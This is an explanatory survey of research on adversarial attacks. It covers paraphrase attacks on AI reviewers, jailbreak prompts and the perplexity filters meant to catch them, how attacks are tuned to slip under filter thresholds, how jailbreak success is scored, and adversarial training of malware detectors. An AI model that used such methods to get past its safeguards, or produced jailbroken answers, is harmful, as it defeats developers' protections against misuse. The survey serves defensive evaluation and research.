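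An attack that searches for rewordings without a constraint on meaning can change what the text says. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested ways to reword the abstracts of research papers so that an AI reviewer would score them higher. Three annotators rated one such unconstrained attack below 1 out of 2 for preserving meaning, though its language was moderately natural.

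### Fluency, suspicion and disagreement about meaning

People can mistake a language model's rewrites for human writing. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), seven people saw pairs of chatbot prompts and tried to pick the one a person had written. They averaged 2.86 correct answers out of 10, when guessing would give 5. They apparently noticed a difference but took the rewrites for the human versions. The prompts were not attacks and had already passed a filter for naturalness, so the result shows only that rewriting does not always arouse suspicion.

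*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) did check attacks on detectors of AI-written text. Three annotators found at least 92 per cent of 300 rewrites fluent and on topic. Attack success rates ranged from 42 to 78 per cent across methods. If the 92 per cent held for every method, removing the rewrites that failed the annotators' check would lower each success rate by at most eight percentage points. But a rewrite can stay on topic and still change what the text claims. An attack also counted as successful if it fooled even one detector.

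A study's results also depend on how precisely it defines "the same meaning". In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning, but disagreed about which claims had changed. The experts in *AtomEval*, who judged whether one specific false claim survived, agreed much more closely. If the definition is vague, two careful studies of the same rewrites could report different valid success rates.

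## Prompts that must read as ordinary requests

A jailbreak prompt is a request worded to make a chatbot give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. Unlike an altered review, it has no original text to preserve, but it must get past any filter in front of the chatbot and produce a useful answer.

Readability became a constraint in 2023, when a prominent automated attack added strings of nonsense to forbidden requests. The strings often worked, but they were so unlike normal writing that a simple program could detect them by their high perplexity.

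### Perplexity on four words

A language model gives each word in a text a probability, based on the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number, which is higher for odder texts. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigns four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely words. If the last word is odd and has a probability of only 0.0001, the product falls to 1/160,000 and the perplexity rises to 160,000^(1/4), or 20. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

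### Why filters score short stretches

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A short piece of nonsense can pass the filter if it is part of a long prompt made mostly of ordinary words. Suppose 90 ordinary words each have a probability of 1 in 10, and 10 nonsense words at the end each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity is 10 for the ordinary words alone, 10,000 for the nonsense words alone, and only about 20 for the whole prompt.

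Many filters therefore move a window of a few tokens along the text and score each position. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) describes a version that blocks the prompt if any window's score exceeds a threshold.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter with five language models. The whole-text filter let through at most 1 per cent of the nonsense attacks, and the windowed filter let through none. But the whole-text filter also rejected 6 per cent of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected 9 per cent. The researchers considered these rates too high for a filter that blocks prompts, and suggested checking high-perplexity prompts further instead.

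Some of these false alarms are hard to avoid. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report, notes that computer code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varied so much between texts that any single threshold would produce many errors. One attack in that study raised the highest perplexity within a text in only 2 of 21 examples.

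### Word pairs and a rolling window of eight

A threat model sets out what an attacker is allowed to do. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposed one in which every prompt has to pass a perplexity filter. They first published the idea in 2024. Their filter uses no neural network, only statistics on pairs of neighbouring tokens:

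1. Count how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, research papers, forum posts and code. Add 1 to each count so that no pair has a probability of zero.
2. Estimate a pair's probability by dividing its count by the count of its first token.
3. Calculate the perplexity of the seven pairs in every run of eight tokens.
4. Reject the prompt if any run scores 38,276 or more. About 99.9 per cent of ordinary text stays below this threshold.

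The same table of counts works for every chatbot, so researchers can compare attacks on different models. They can also see which pair made a prompt fail. Counts of longer sequences were worse at separating nonsense from ordinary text, because many ordinary long sequences never occur in the counted text.

The threshold is lenient. A run of eight tokens still passes, with a perplexity of about 37,300, when six of its adjacent pairs each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the seventh has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

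The 99.9 per cent figure also applies mainly to English. When the researchers translated 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected 69 per cent of the Finnish versions and 29 per cent of the German ones, but only one of the English originals and none of the Chinese versions. A translated request reads as naturally to a Finnish reader as the original does to an English one, so these rejections reflect the text that the researchers counted.

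### Success with and without the constraint

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models. GCG and PRS search for effective tokens without regard to readability, while the other three are designed to produce fairly fluent text. The table shows average success rates for the original attacks, for the same attacks with the filter applied afterwards, and for versions that stayed within the filter's limit during the search.

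| Attack | No filter | Filtering afterwards | Constraint inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The paper prints 9 per cent for GCG with filtering afterwards, but its figures for the ten models average 0.9 per cent.

Filtering prompts only after the attack makes the constraint look far more protective than it is, as it did with the network traffic that Simonetto and colleagues studied. The filter removed every successful PRS prompt, but a version of PRS adapted to the filter lost only seven percentage points on average. Its success rate fell from 82 to 63 per cent against Llama 2 7B, but only from 97 to 96 per cent against the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

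Prompts that passed the filter were still unreadable. On Llama 2 7B, adapting PRS to the filter cut the median word-pair perplexity of its prompts from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold. Their median perplexity under Llama 2 fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, which is still very high. The adapted example in the paper contains more common words than the original, but they don't form sentences.

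A stricter threshold limits the attack more. When the threshold let through only 95 per cent of ordinary text, PRS succeeded against Llama 2 7B no more than about 25 per cent of the time in a test on 50 requests. But a service that blocked 5 per cent of ordinary text would annoy many of its users.

### The computing budget

An attacker who can try more candidates has a better chance of finding one that passes the filter and works. Boreiko and colleagues therefore reported how many arithmetic operations each attack needed, including those performed by helper models. They also tested the PRS attack on 50 requests to Llama 2 7B to compare their filter with one that uses the target model's own perplexity.

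| Filter | Success rate | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34 quadrillion |
| Word pairs | 62% | 52 quadrillion |
| The model's own perplexity, in windows | 62% | 234 quadrillion |

The filter based on the model's own perplexity stopped no more attacks than the word-pair filter, but attacks against it took about 4.5 times as much compute. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter can create a false sense of security, because researchers with limited compute may give up before they find the prompts that work.

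This may help explain why the 2023 results looked more reassuring. Jain and colleagues had tested an attack that tried to keep perplexity low, and it soon became no more effective than the plain harmful request. They cautioned that this result held for the search methods then available, but argued that a defence is valuable if it greatly raises an attacker's costs, since real attackers have limited budgets. Both points are sound, because a high cost deters some attackers but does not show that no working prompt exists.

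Counting operations can overstate an attacker's difficulty, because once someone has found a working prompt, others can simply copy it. It can also understate the difficulty, because PRS starts from a ready-made template and the count leaves out the work that went into it. The five attacks used different stopping rules and did not all have the same budget, so the table of success rates does not prove that fluent attacks are weaker in general.

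### An audit in which the detector never fired

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defences against jailbreak prompts written in normal language. They gathered 100 prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and sent them to six open models. Nobody had tuned the prompts to get past a particular filter.

The researchers scored each combination of prompt and model at five perplexity thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. A separate heuristic based on token ratios blocked 803 other records.

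The result rests on only 100 prompts, although there are 3,000 records, because a prompt has the same wording whichever model receives it, and if the strictest threshold flags nothing, the four looser ones cannot flag anything either. Each combination appears five times, so the 346 records correspond to about 69 successful attacks. Even if the 100 prompts were a random sample, the detector might flag up to 3 per cent of all such prompts, since a detector with that rate would miss all 100 about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

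All the records also come from fluent prompts, so none confirms that this detector would have flagged nonsense. Other evidence makes a faulty detector less likely to be the whole explanation. Pratap and colleagues cite an earlier finding that nearly 90 per cent of GCG's strings had a perplexity above 1,000, and the inventors of the perplexity filter had warned that it does not work on prompts written by people. The Google report likewise found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text, but not against one whose text was readable.

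Getting past the perplexity filter was not enough for an attack to succeed. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while one answered 56. The model's own training affected the results much more than the filter did.

Requiring prompts to be fluent blocks attacks that search for effective tokens without regard to meaning, and it makes the search harder for attacks that try to keep their prompts fluent. It has almost no effect on attacks that start from ordinary sentences, because these are already fluent.

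### Fluent but not ordinary

A text has low perplexity when its words are easy to predict, but a person may not find the request ordinary. Jain and colleagues set their thresholds so that every plainly worded harmful request in their collection passed, though a reader would understand those requests and be alarmed by them. The sample prompt that Pratap and colleagues print is grammatical, but it is so long and contrived that a moderator would probably notice it.

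Researchers often use perplexity as a substitute for human judgement. *One Leak Away* (2025), for example, calls its prompts natural because their average perplexity is below a threshold. *PAPILLON* (2024) asked people to rate naturalness, and they gave 50 machine-written jailbreak prompts an average of 4.60 and 50 handwritten ones 3.66. But the paper defined naturalness as readability, so a clearly written but obviously suspicious prompt could score well.

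*GASP* (2024) used a better design, asking separately which prompt in each set of four attacks was the most readable and which seemed suspicious. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) had GPT-4o pick the most natural and direct prompt from several attacks. GPT-4o made this choice five times for each request, with the prompts in random order so that position would not decide the outcome. The researchers concluded that their own method's prompts were the most natural.

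These comparisons rank attacks against one another, so the most natural of several jailbreak prompts may still look odd beside a real request. None of these four studies tests this directly by mixing jailbreak prompts with genuine ones and asking people to tell them apart, as SCOOTER does with photographs.

How much such a test matters depends on whether people read the prompts. Jain and colleagues observe that people do not check what users send to a language model, so an attacker gains little by making a prompt look innocent. A company whose staff review suspicious conversations would be an exception.

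### Scoring the answer

An attacker can get past every filter and still receive a useless answer, which many judges count as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43 per cent success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The full answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests with checkable answers and a method for scoring the replies. A language model judges whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5, and the method rescales them to between 0 and 1:

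score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that answers the request and receives 3 for specificity and 4 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 0.75) ÷ 2, or 0.625. A reply that agrees to the request but has no content scores 0, the same as a refusal.

The researchers tested the method by having five people rate 1,361 replies and comparing the ratings with several automatic scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

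| Scoring method | Average difference from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Absence of refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| GPT-4, asked how harmful the reply is | +0.21 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |

Checking only for refusal phrases overstated attack success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Boreiko and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, so empty answers probably inflate their success rates only slightly.

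Most of the 37 attacks that Souly and colleagues tested scored poorly, and only two averaged above 0.5 against GPT-4o. An attacker who could use the best attack for each request would have averaged 0.95, however, so the low averages do not show that GPT-4o was safe. Taking the highest of many scores also selects those that the scorer mistakenly set too high, but this is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

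In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much success rates can shrink under these criteria. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 26.8% |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 52.7% |

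Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks by the first measure and the lowest by the second. The researchers read 50 of the replies to translated requests, and 31 were just the request translated back into English. The persuasion attack's success rate fell much less between the two measures.

These figures are approximate, because Nguyen and colleagues used a different language model as the scorer from the one Souly and colleagues used, and did not check its accuracy against human labels. The attacks also had different numbers of attempts, which can matter as much as the wording. In another experiment, the researchers sent each of the 50 requests, unchanged, 100 times to Llama 2. Every request received at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and half received at least one that met the StrongREJECT criteria. One researcher, reading informally, put the share at 42 per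 cent. A fair test of an attack therefore has to compare it with the plain request sent the same number of times.

### The jailbreak tax

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and a judge may lack the expertise to notice. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless topics, such as school mathematics, then used eight jailbreaks to obtain answers and checked whether these were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

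tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is calculated only on questions that the model answered, so refusals do not count as wrong answers. The valid attack success rate is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. Suppose a model originally gets 80 per cent of questions right, and a jailbreak with a tax of 25 per cent gets it to answer 90 per cent of them. The accuracy of those answers is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, and the valid rate is 0.90 × 0.60, or 54 per cent.

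The tax varied greatly between attacks and was as high as 92 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of the school problems. Under PAIR, which had a tax of 91 per cent, it solved about 8 per cent of those it answered. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, but one of these got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions.

The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's built-in refusals by rewording mathematics problems to mention harmful topics. Two attacks obtained answers more than 99 per cent of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent across the attacks tested. To check that the rewording had not made the problems harder, they compared these results with those for versions about harmless fantasy topics.

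Answers tended to lose the most accuracy when the attack substantially rewrote the request. Some of the wrong answers may therefore be correct answers to the altered question, as with the reworded factual claims in *AtomEval*, though the attacker still gets the wrong information.

Researchers disagree about whether more successful attacks lower the quality of a model's answers more. Souly and colleagues sent jailbreak prompts to a model without safety training, and sent GPT-4o harmless exam questions in jailbreak form. In both tests, the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship, but they compared only eight attacks.

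They also found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Newer evidence from Anthropic suggests that more capable models do lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning. The attack that best evaded Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 per cent.

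Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. This probably puts their figures below those of Nikolić and colleagues, but it does not explain the difference between Haiku and Opus, since both models were tested the same way. The researchers advise developers not to rely on poor answers to protect against misuse.

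The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8 per cent on the question set that required the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on the set that required the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40 per cent of its performance under some of the jailbreaks.

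## Whether defences need realistic attacks for training

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the right answers on attacked inputs, needs many attacked examples. Realistic ones take a lot of work to make, because someone has to build each altered program or text and check that it still works. Attacks that edit only a model's features take much less work, but many of the results match no real object. If training on such unrealistic examples also protected a model against realistic attacks, defenders could avoid much of the work of making realistic ones.

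### How a model learns from attacked examples

A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss small. Adversarial training does the same for the most damaging allowed change to each input:

minimise over θ: average of [max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here x is the input's features, δ is a change to them, y is the correct label and L is the loss. Training alternates between two steps:

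1. For each training input, search for the allowed change that raises the loss most.
2. Adjust the model so that it gives the altered inputs their original labels, then attack the adjusted model.

The first step often uses PGD (projected gradient descent), which changes the features in small increments that raise the loss and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds a set limit. In a simpler version of the defence, adversarial retraining, developers attack the model once, add the altered inputs to the training data and train again.

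Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared how long realistic and unrealistic attacks take to generate examples. For Windows malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, which alters the program file and runs it in a sandbox, took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, 1,500 examples take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. The difference was much smaller for text and network traffic, where realistic attacks took about four to eight times as long as unrealistic ones.

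### Texts, botnets and Windows malware

The researchers trained some copies of each model on unrealistic examples and others on the same number of realistic ones. They then ran realistic attacks on all the copies. The table shows the share of attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly.

| Task | Realistic attack | Unrealistic training attack | No hardening | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
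|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet Neris | FENCE | PGD | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet Rbot | FENCE | PGD | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet Virut | FENCE | PGD | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | PGD | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |
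| Windows malware | AIMED | MoEvA2, with rules | 76.3% | 75.8% | 95.2% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | MoEvA2, without rules | 76.3% | 75.4% | 95.2% |

DeepWordBug misspells words, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". Training on its texts gave some protection against TextFooler and PWWS, two attacks that swap synonyms, but only 12 to 56 per cent as much as training on TextFooler's texts, depending on the collection and the attack. Training for four times as long did not close the gap.

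Dyrmishi and colleagues classed TextFooler as realistic based on its design and on a proofreading tool, which filtered out 7.3 per cent of its successful texts, compared with 87.4 per cent of DeepWordBug's. This overstates its realism, because human readers in the 2023 study by some of the same researchers judged most of TextFooler's reviews to be computer-altered. The text results are therefore better evidence that training on misspellings transfers poorly to synonyms than that realism itself helps.

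The detectors in this test looked for traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. The FENCE attack changes traffic features but keeps them consistent, so that more packets also mean more bytes. None of PGD's records were consistent in this way, yet the detectors trained on them caught every record that FENCE produced.

PGD training also harmed ordinary detection less than FENCE training did. On the Virut collection, the chance that the detector ranked a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one fell from 80.0 per cent to 78.8 per cent with PGD and to 71.9 per cent with FENCE. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A perfect score against FENCE means only that one search failed, and FENCE edits features, although its designers intended the results to be convertible into real traffic.

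With Windows malware, only training on AIMED's own examples improved the detector. Training on examples from the version of MoEvA2 with rules, which searches for altered features, did not help, although all its feature lists obeyed the known constraints. Nor did raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to PGD. The detector was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. PGD cannot attack such a model directly, so the researchers made the PGD examples against a neural network trained on the same data. This may explain part of PGD's failure, but not MoEvA2's, because MoEvA2 does not need a neural network. The test also favoured AIMED, which supplied both the training examples and the final attack, so the 95.2 per cent may not hold against other attacks on real programs.

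### Direction, distance and changed features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different outcomes by how closely the unrealistic examples resembled the realistic ones. They compared the direction of the changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They also defined a measure of distance:

aggressiveness = distance from the original to its altered version ÷ distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class

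If an altered malware file lies 3 units from its original, and the nearest harmless file lies 6 units away, the aggressiveness is 0.5.

| Task | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnets | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 |

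The unrealistic malware examples moved very little, and in a different direction from AIMED's, so training on them did not prepare the detector for AIMED's. The attacks also changed different features: AIMED altered many that record imported functions, while MoEvA2 altered only those that record how often each byte value occurs. In the botnet case, PGD and FENCE both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature.

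The explanation fits the malware result well but does not account for the difference between texts and botnets. The directions were about equally similar in both, and the distances matched better for texts, yet only the botnet detectors gained full protection. The researchers add that TextFooler's examples were more widely spread than DeepWordBug's misspellings, which therefore missed some of the weak spots. That is plausible, but differences in models and training procedures across the three domains could also have contributed.

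### A few strict examples or many loose ones

Morris and colleagues compared two sets of training examples made from the same 9,595 short reviews of films. The original TextFooler produced 7,382 altered reviews, and TFAdjusted produced 825 because it has stricter limits on meaning and grammar. They added each set to the original training data and trained BERT five times per set. TextFooler's reviews lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither set significantly changed robustness when the researchers attacked the models again.

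The accuracy result may be due to the size of the training sets as much as the quality of the attacks, since the TextFooler set was nine times as large as the other. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler reviews would have separated the two effects.

Morris and colleagues' robustness result seems to conflict with that of Dyrmishi and colleagues, who tripled accuracy under attack on film reviews by training on TextFooler's examples. But Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked the model again in each round and trained only on altered reviews after the first round, whereas Morris and colleagues added one fixed set of altered reviews to the originals. Chance may matter too, since Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied considerably between training runs. They suggest that TextFooler's developers may have reported an improvement because they trained only one model of each kind.

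### An antivirus model trained on altered reports

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model used in a commercial antivirus product. The model uses a sandbox report to classify a program as malicious or benign. Their method, AutoRobust, edits the reports rather than the programs, but makes only changes that an altered program could cause. For example, it can add a file or a function call, or replace a file name wherever it occurs. It does not remove entries, because an attacker would have to rewrite the program's source code to do that.

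Working on reports reduced the training time to about 45 hours. The researchers estimate that building and running a new program after every change would have taken seven years.

A second model, the attacker, learned by trial and error which edits made malware look harmless. After each of 15 rounds, the researchers retrained the detector on altered and unaltered reports. They then trained a new attacker from scratch for the final test, because the old one might not have found the remaining weaknesses. The table shows how well the detector told malware from harmless programs.

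| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits | Attack success, up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| On unrealistic, gradient-based examples | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The paper also includes a theorem that a detector resists attack with probability p if and only if the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p. This is close to a definition. Applying it requires the best possible attacker, and the experiment had only the best one that training found.

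The robustness claim covers one model and a fixed set of edits to 13 parts of the report. The malware came from three families and ran without an internet connection. The researchers confirmed on a handful of runs that programs could produce such edits without breaking, but they did not attack the hardened model with altered programs. Training and the final test allowed the same edits, which helps explain why AutoRobust did so much better than MoEvA2 did against AIMED.

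### The case for covering a larger set

In *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (2023), Doan, Yang and colleagues argue that defenders do not need realistic examples. They rely on the first theorem of the 2020 model, which holds that if no permitted change to a program's features can evade a detector, no working altered version of the program can either. A detector that resists every feature change within the training limit should therefore resist realistic attacks too.

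The argument is valid, but it assumes that the limit includes the realistic changes and that the detector resists every change within it. Training does not guarantee the second condition. In a test on features from a collection of 20 million Windows files, the researchers' best detector caught 95.5 per cent of malware before any attack, 90.5 per cent when PGD could change each feature by up to 0.05, and 23.1 per cent when the limit was 0.3.

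The hardened detector still caught 99.9 per cent of the altered malware files in each of two sets. The same type of network without adversarial training caught 72.5 and 83.1 per cent. One set used the padding method that William Fleshman had used to win the 2019 evasion contest. But nobody had tailored either set to the hardened detector, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, April 2026) shows what can happen when the limit leaves out realistic changes. Li, Akil and Bertino tested a detector that converts each Windows program into a picture. PGD could change every pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255. The realistic attack, MalGuise, redirects some of the program's calls through added code, which affects few parts of the picture but probably changes some pixels by far more than 8/255.

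| Training | MalGuise succeeds | Ordinary malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Six versions with PGD | 10.2 to 15.0% | 57.5 to 69.0% |
| MalGuise on recent malware | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise on recent and older malware | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training detectors with PGD did not consistently protect them against MalGuise, and those trained with the larger limit also caught at least ten percentage points less ordinary malware. PGD fooled the detectors trained on MalGuise every time. That matters less in practice, because PGD slightly changes nearly every byte, so the resulting program would almost certainly not run. Li and colleagues measured evasion only on malware that all nine detectors had caught before the attack, so the rates apply to the most easily recognised files.

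### The case for training only on what attackers can build

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue the opposite, that developers should train a model on all the changes a real attacker can make, and possibly only on those. Training on unrealistic attacks can waste effort on impossible inputs and miss possible ones. It can also lower accuracy, for instance if an attack gives malware the features of a harmless program and the detector then learns to flag both.

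The strongest evidence against requiring realism comes from Android malware. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, revised November 2025), Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues trained detectors on two unrealistic attacks, PGD and JSMA, and two realistic ones, PK-Greedy (the 2020 attack that copies code from harmless apps) and EvadeDroid (a separate attack that also works on apps). The table shows how often the hardened detectors caught each realistic attack, and their F1 scores on unaltered apps.

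| Detector | Trained on | F1, unaltered apps | Caught PK-Greedy | Caught EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | PGD | 89.7% | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| Neural network | JSMA | 89.0% | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| Neural network | PK-Greedy | 89.1% | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| Linear model | PGD | 72.6% | 46.1% | 49.0% |
| Linear model | JSMA | 82.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Linear model | PK-Greedy | 85.1% | 9.7% | 0.6% |

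Without hardening, the neural network's F1 score was 88.9 per cent and the linear model's was 86.1 per cent. Training on unrealistic attacks therefore did not lower the neural network's score, while training with PGD lowered the linear model's by 13.5 points but gave it by far its best protection.

Training on PK-Greedy protected the neural network well against PK-Greedy but hardly at all against EvadeDroid. Training on EvadeDroid's examples did not give good protection even against EvadeDroid. In a test that allowed more changes, the network trained on those examples caught 17.7 per cent of EvadeDroid's apps, compared with 50.9 per cent after training on JSMA. A set of realistic examples can therefore be too narrow, as the unrealistic ones were for Windows malware.

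Training on realistic attacks can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues added older malware altered by MalGuise to the training data, the detector caught less than half as much ordinary malware as before. Training time rose from under an hour to more than 18 hours, yet MalGuise's success rate fell by only two percentage points. They attribute the lower accuracy to MalGuise's changes, which are specific to each program and left the altered older files resembling neither ordinary malware nor the newer files.

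Defences sometimes need realistic attacks for training, but not always. In these studies, protection depended mainly on whether the training examples covered the kinds of changes the attacker used, so a realistic example is useful only if it adds to that coverage. A developer can start with unrealistic examples, which take seconds to make, but has to test the result with several realistic attacks, including some left out of training. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware contest with separate tracks for attacks on features and attacks on apps, which makes it harder to present success against feature attacks as protection against app attacks.

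Developers can also reduce their dependence on attacked examples by choosing features that attackers cannot easily manipulate. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* recommends this approach because attackers can change almost any feature of a program file by adding useless material. The paper proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector applied to a suitable set of features. A monotone detector's score never falls when the value of a feature increases. Suitable features may still be hard to find, but the proof gives developers a design goal that does not depend on predicting the next attack.
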